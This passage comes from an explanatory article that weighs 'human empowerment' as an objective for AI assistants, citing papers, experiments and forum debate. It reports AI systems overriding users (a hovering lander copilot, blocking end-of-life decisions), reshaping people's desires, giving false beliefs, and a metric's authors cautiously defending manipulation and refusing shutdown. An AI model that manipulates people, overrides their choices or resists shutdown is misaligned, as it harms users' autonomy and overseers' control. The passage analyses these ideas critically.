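where ξ sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham choose ξ = 1. Each person then contributes a fraction, one divided by the effective number of goals they can attain, and the robot tries to keep the sum of the fractions small.

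Suppose Ann and Ben each have two options. Their fractions are ½ and ½, which add up to 1. If the robot leaves Ann with only one option, her fraction becomes 1, and the sum is above 1 no matter how many options Ben gains. If Ben ends up with 1,024, the plain sum of bits rises from 2 to 10, while *P* falls from 0 to −0.001. More generally, halving one person's options never raises *P* if the only person who benefits already has at least as many.

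The robot can still make smaller trades. When Ann and Ben both have many options, it may take one option from Ann if Ben gains at least two. If Ben already has twice as many as Ann, he has to gain at least five.

The protection has gaps, though. If Ben has only one option, and so no choice, the robot would take Ann's last choice to give Ben three options. It would also take Ann's last choice if this let two other people go from two options each to five. Heitzig and Potham (2026) show that protecting a last choice against gains to *k* others requires ξ to be at least log₂(*k* + 1), which is about 33 for eight billion people. At that value, if one person with 1 bit loses a tenth of a bit, no gain to eight others with 1 bit each can make up for it.

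The rule also doesn't guarantee that the robot will choose the better-scoring action. Heitzig and Potham have it choose such actions more often, but not always, in case the metric misses something important. Leaving Ann her choice scores only slightly better than giving Ben 1,024 options, so with the settings from their gridworld experiment, a robot facing just those two outcomes would leave Ann her choice about 50.1% of the time.

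The rule rests on the value judgement that people with few options have a claim that gains to others cannot easily override. Heitzig and Potham accept that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, an idea from welfare economics. Someone who cares about total benefit would object that the rule forbids halving Ann's options even if Ben, who starts with just as many, would get a thousand times more. The rule also treats everyone alike, so the person who pays for an assistant gets no priority over a bystander.

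Awkwardly, the formula's total also falls whenever someone is born, however many options that person has, because each person adds a positive fraction to the sum. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings and leave them unresolved.

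## Does keeping options open give people what they want?

Even if a robot could measure everyone's empowerment and share it out fairly, it would count every distinguishable outcome equally, whether or not anyone wants it. A person who can reach a hospital, a school, a park and a friend's house has 2 bits of empowerment, the same as a person who can reach four car parks.

Empowerment also penalizes any choice that rules out others, even though people often want to make such choices. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to empower simulated people. They give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday, and they call this conflict with people's goals perhaps the main risk of the approach.

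### A copilot that would not land

Du and colleagues ran into the problem in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft to a landing site with a main thruster and two side thrusters. Most people find it very difficult. Du and colleagues trained an AI copilot that could override the player's inputs. It could not see the landing site, but it had a record of the player's last 20 actions. Its reward was

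$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c \cdot \mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The first term rewards a successful landing, the second estimates the player's empowerment, and *c* sets how much the estimate counts. The estimate uses the variance proxy with ten random flights from each state.

They tried values of *c* from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 worked best. The share of successful landings with simulated pilots was as follows:

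| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without empowerment | Copilot with empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways only | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% of the time with the other. They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. Their comments suggest that it steadied the craft but left them with less control over the side thrusters.

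When *c*, the weight on empowerment, was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A hovering craft can still reach many places, but landing ends the game, so no later action has any effect and exact empowerment is zero. A more accurate estimate of empowerment would therefore not have helped. The version that worked had a separate reward for landing, so the experiment supports adding empowerment to a goal but not replacing the goal with it.

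Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, rewarded an assistant for increasing another agent's choice. They estimated choice in three ways, one of which equals effective empowerment when nothing happens by chance. All three estimates were lowest in a dead end. Their short-horizon assistant blocked a dead-end tunnel because its objective counted the loss of choice inside but not the reward at the end.

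### Do long-term goals converge on power?

Cannell thinks such failures come from not looking far enough ahead. His argument rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Someone who wants to write novels and someone who wants to cure a disease both need health, knowledge and money. The further ahead they plan, he argues, the more their best plans resemble plans for gaining power. A far-sighted AI could therefore serve both by empowering them, without a detailed model of their values. He also thinks it would be dangerous to build in the values that differ most from empowerment, because they are the most likely to change.

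In a comment under the post, he writes the claim as a limit. Let *V* be the value a person gives to each future state *w*, *P* a measure of power, and γ a discount factor, so that a state *t* steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now. If *f* returns the best plan for a given total, then for a wide class of values

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} f\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t P(w_t)\Big) \approx f\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t V(w_t)\Big)$$

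The proven results are weaker. Turner and colleagues compared two actions, one of which leads to a set of futures that contains a copy of the other's. They proved that for most ways of assigning rewards to states, the action with the larger set is more likely to be the best one. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite this result to support their method, but note that it does not guarantee anything about any single agent.

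Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment *E* and the average reward *J* that a person obtains:

$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{E}$$

Here *e* is about 2.718, and β again describes how good the person's judgement is. The proof assumes a long enough horizon, a world in which every state can eventually be reached, and goals spread uniformly over all the possibilities. *J* is an average over all those goals, so it can be high even if a particular person gets nothing they want. These results make empowerment a sensible guess when an assistant knows nothing about someone's goals, but they don't justify ignoring what it does know.

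### Saving without spending

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Cannell's post, objects that an AI that only wants people to be powerful would oppose their using that power, because they might use it up. The convergence argument makes this problem worse. Suppose someone's savings grow by 5% a year, and they can spend them only once, on something they value at the amount spent. Waiting another year multiplies the value by 1.05γ, where γ is the yearly discount factor. If γ is above about 0.952, waiting is always better. Their best plan then matches the best plan for gaining power, but only because neither plan ever includes spending the money.

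Cannell grants that long-term planning favours saving. He suggests giving the AI a discount rate like a human's, or having it learn people's short-term values directly and using empowerment only for the long term. He says this is why the title includes "almost". This is a sensible repair, but it requires the AI to learn some human values. Stephen Zhao, another commenter, points out that somebody also has to decide where the long term begins. If the cutoff is too near, the AI is short-sighted, and if it is too far away, the AI never lets people spend.

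Cannell also argues that most spending exchanges one kind of power for another. On this view, spending money on an evening with friends gains social influence, while an expensive meal eaten alone at home is one of the few true losses. This reply is less convincing, because almost any loss of options can be redescribed as a gain of different ones, which makes the claim hard to test. Even if an AI could compare these gains and losses, it would still object to every evening out that left the person with less power overall.

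People give up options for things they value in the long term, as well as for short-term pleasures. Having a child, for example, reduces parents' freedom for decades. Cannell himself says that an AI empowering a narrow group of people might seek to end reproduction, although he expects this tendency to weaken if the AI serves humanity more broadly. Another commenter adds that the values that differ most from power decide what kind of future people get. Cannell answers that competition will favour power-related values anyway once humans have moved beyond biology. Even if he is right, that does not give people today a reason to want an AI that speeds up the change.

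### Giving up options on purpose

The commenter JenniferRM asks what the AI would do if someone decided to die after 500 years of a full life. Cannell replies that an AI devoted solely to that person's empowerment would always oppose the decision, though by then it might have made them powerful enough to ignore its opposition. JenniferRM answers that the design has failed if people have to overpower an AI or negotiate with it to get something they may validly want.

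Zhao gives less extreme examples, such as tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree in protest. In both cases, people want to commit to a decision and accept losing options as part of it.

Cannell later argues that preventing suicide counts in empowerment's favour, because any fully aligned AI would do the same. He imagines a happy man called Bob who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour. Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and would probably still accept a cure. The argument is persuasive for Bob and for others whose suffering could be relieved. It is much weaker for a considered decision at the end of life, which several countries allow people to act on, and it does not address the protesters. Cannell also accepts that his convergence result fails for agents who want to die.

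Zhao concludes that human empowerment is not safe to maximise, and cites the hovering copilot. Cannell replies that the copilot worked with the right settings and that the game is too short for goals to converge. He argues that if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years to live after landing, landing safely would be the empowering choice. He is probably right about the lander. But Zhao was objecting to maximising empowerment, and the successful copilot combined empowerment, at a carefully tuned weight, with another goal. No one has tested whether a long enough horizon would make the tuning unnecessary.

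### Raising the score without serving the person

An AI could also raise people's empowerment scores in ways that do them no good. The following cases are all based on argument or mathematics, not experiment.

| What the AI does | Measure that favours it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds a person's actions back to their senses | Channel capacity to sensors | Argued by Cannell |
| Scrambles the effects of a person's actions | Channel capacity to world states | Argued by a commenter |
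| Makes a person hungrier for power | Long-term empowerment | Argued by Steiner |
| Unsettles a person's habits | Effective empowerment | Follows from the definition |
| Gives people false beliefs about each other | Heitzig–Potham power | Derived by Heitzig and Potham |
| Withholds the means of self-harm | Heitzig–Potham power | Derived by Heitzig and Potham |

In response to Cannell's remedy for mirrors, a commenter argues that if only effects on the world count, an AI could put a person in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every action would affect the outcome, so the capacity would be enormous, but the person could not steer towards anything they wanted.

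A smaller version is a panel of eight unlabelled buttons that each do something different. The panel gives a person 3 bits of empowerment whether or not the buttons are labelled. If each button fulfils a different goal and the person has to guess, the Heitzig–Potham metric with ζ = 2 gives −3 bits. Heitzig and Potham find that a robot using their metric would generally label the buttons if it thought the person was rational enough to use the labels. So a measure that includes what people know can avoid this problem.

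Steiner's worry about desires is harder to dismiss. He expects the AI to persuade people to want power for its own sake, or to rewrite them so that they do. Changing desires would not raise the score of any single state under the 2005 formula, which does not depend on what anyone wants. But an AI that adds up scores over many years would benefit if people hoarded power. Cannell replies that the AI has no reason to change people's long-term goals, that a superhuman AI would do better to generate the wealth itself, and that it must preserve people's identity. Steiner answers that preserving identity only limits how far the AI can change people and does not remove its incentive to change them. Cannell concedes that the AI might want people to care more about the distant future. In his original post, he also expects it to influence people with "clever words" and eventually to seek changes to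 their minds.

Effective empowerment gives people with settled habits a low score, so an assistant has a more direct incentive to disrupt those habits. If someone always orders tea, the assistant could raise their score from 0 bits to 1 by getting them to toss a coin between tea and coffee.

A robot that maximised people's power might give them false beliefs about each other if accurate beliefs would lead them to do badly. For example, two neighbours might drain a shared well if they knew the truth about each other's plans, but take less water if each believed the other was holding back. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between how people expect others to behave and how the others really behave. They also cautiously defend such manipulation, as they do refusing shutdown, on the grounds that it happens only when it increases total human power. Many people would still object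 to it, and a measure of power cannot account for that objection.

Heitzig and Potham's robot also weighs the power that a dangerous object gives a person now against the power they would lose if they hurt themselves. It hands the object over only if it considers the person rational enough and very unlikely to come to harm. A careful friend would do the same in a crisis. But for a motorbike, the same calculation would include the mobility and the risk of injury and leave out the pleasure of riding.

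### The trouble with serving people's goals

An alternative to maximising empowerment is to infer what people want and help them get it. Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid where four blocks surrounded a simulated person. When the assistant chose between two possible goals, one of them correct, the person always reached the goal, in 2.57 steps on average. The person succeeded in only 55% of trials when the true goal was missing from the assistant's list, and in 50% when the assistant treated every square as a possible goal. With an assistant that maximised empowerment, the person always succeeded but took 4.8 steps.

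The goal-inferring assistant failed when it put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it never corrected the mistake. An empowerment assistant would have moved the block. Du and colleagues recommend inferring goals when the assistant can do so accurately, and suggest combining the two methods.

Goals also change, and an assistant may change them. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that a system that optimises for people's intentions will tend to reshape them, because people with fewer and more predictable wishes are easier to satisfy. This can happen even if the system is truthful and does not seek power. In the paper's simulations, AI systems that could affect people's values changed them drastically, even when the systems' influence was ten to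 a hundred times weaker than other influences.

Mitelut and colleagues conclude that AI systems should protect long-term human agency as a separate objective. That supports including something like empowerment among an AI's objectives, but not maximising it. They also want AI systems, rather than the people concerned, to do more of the judging of whether agency is at risk. An AI that overrules someone to protect their agency raises the same problem as one that stops them riding a motorbike.

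### Assistants trained to empower

The newer assistants mostly use effective empowerment because they can estimate it from observed behaviour. Myers and colleagues tested theirs in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate human players. They did not test it with real people. In three kitchens, the team's reward was 21% to 40% higher than with a randomly acting assistant, while Du and colleagues' variance method did no better than random in any of them. In one kitchen, Myers and colleagues' assistant followed the cook's lead, waiting for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then adding another, although finishing a second, nearly full pot might have been quicker.

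*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to programming. Because predictable text carries little information about what the programmer will do next, the assistant learns to write the predictable part and stop where a real decision begins. For each training example, a language model finds the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, which was 1 in 16 for the version in the user study. For the training data, another AI model wrote solutions to 4,138 programming problems in place of a human.

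In tests with a simulated programmer, the method raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a baseline trained to imitate the programmer's text. The 18-person study compared the method with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion.

| Measure in the user study | Empowerment assistant | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
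| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People liked an assistant that interrupted less and left the decisions to them. This result is useful, but the method measures predictability, which gives only an upper bound on empowerment. One could also defend its rule, "write the obvious and stop", without mentioning empowerment. Unlike the lander's copilot, the assistant could not override its user, because the programmer was free to reject every suggestion. The result therefore offers little evidence about an AI that can act against a person's wishes.

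### Capacities or values?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They state that this definition concerns "outcomes, not capacities", and it has almost nothing to do with the number of options a person has.

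Each definition can count someone as disempowered when the other does not. A prisoner has few options but can still see the situation clearly and act on their own values, so Sharma and colleagues would not count them as disempowered. Someone who sends a partner a message that an AI wrote, and later feels "it wasn't me", could have sent any message they liked, so their empowerment never fell. Sharma and colleagues would still count them as disempowered.

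Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. On a test set, over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. Because transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment, such as a chatbot confirming a delusion or a user handing over moral decisions.

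Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Users showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% and of having acted against their values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think the last two figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The programming study therefore tested an empowerment assistant in a field where this kind of harm is rare.

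A person's values are at least as hard to observe as their goals, so an assistant designed around this definition would face the inference problem that empowerment was meant to avoid. User ratings would not solve this problem, because in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.
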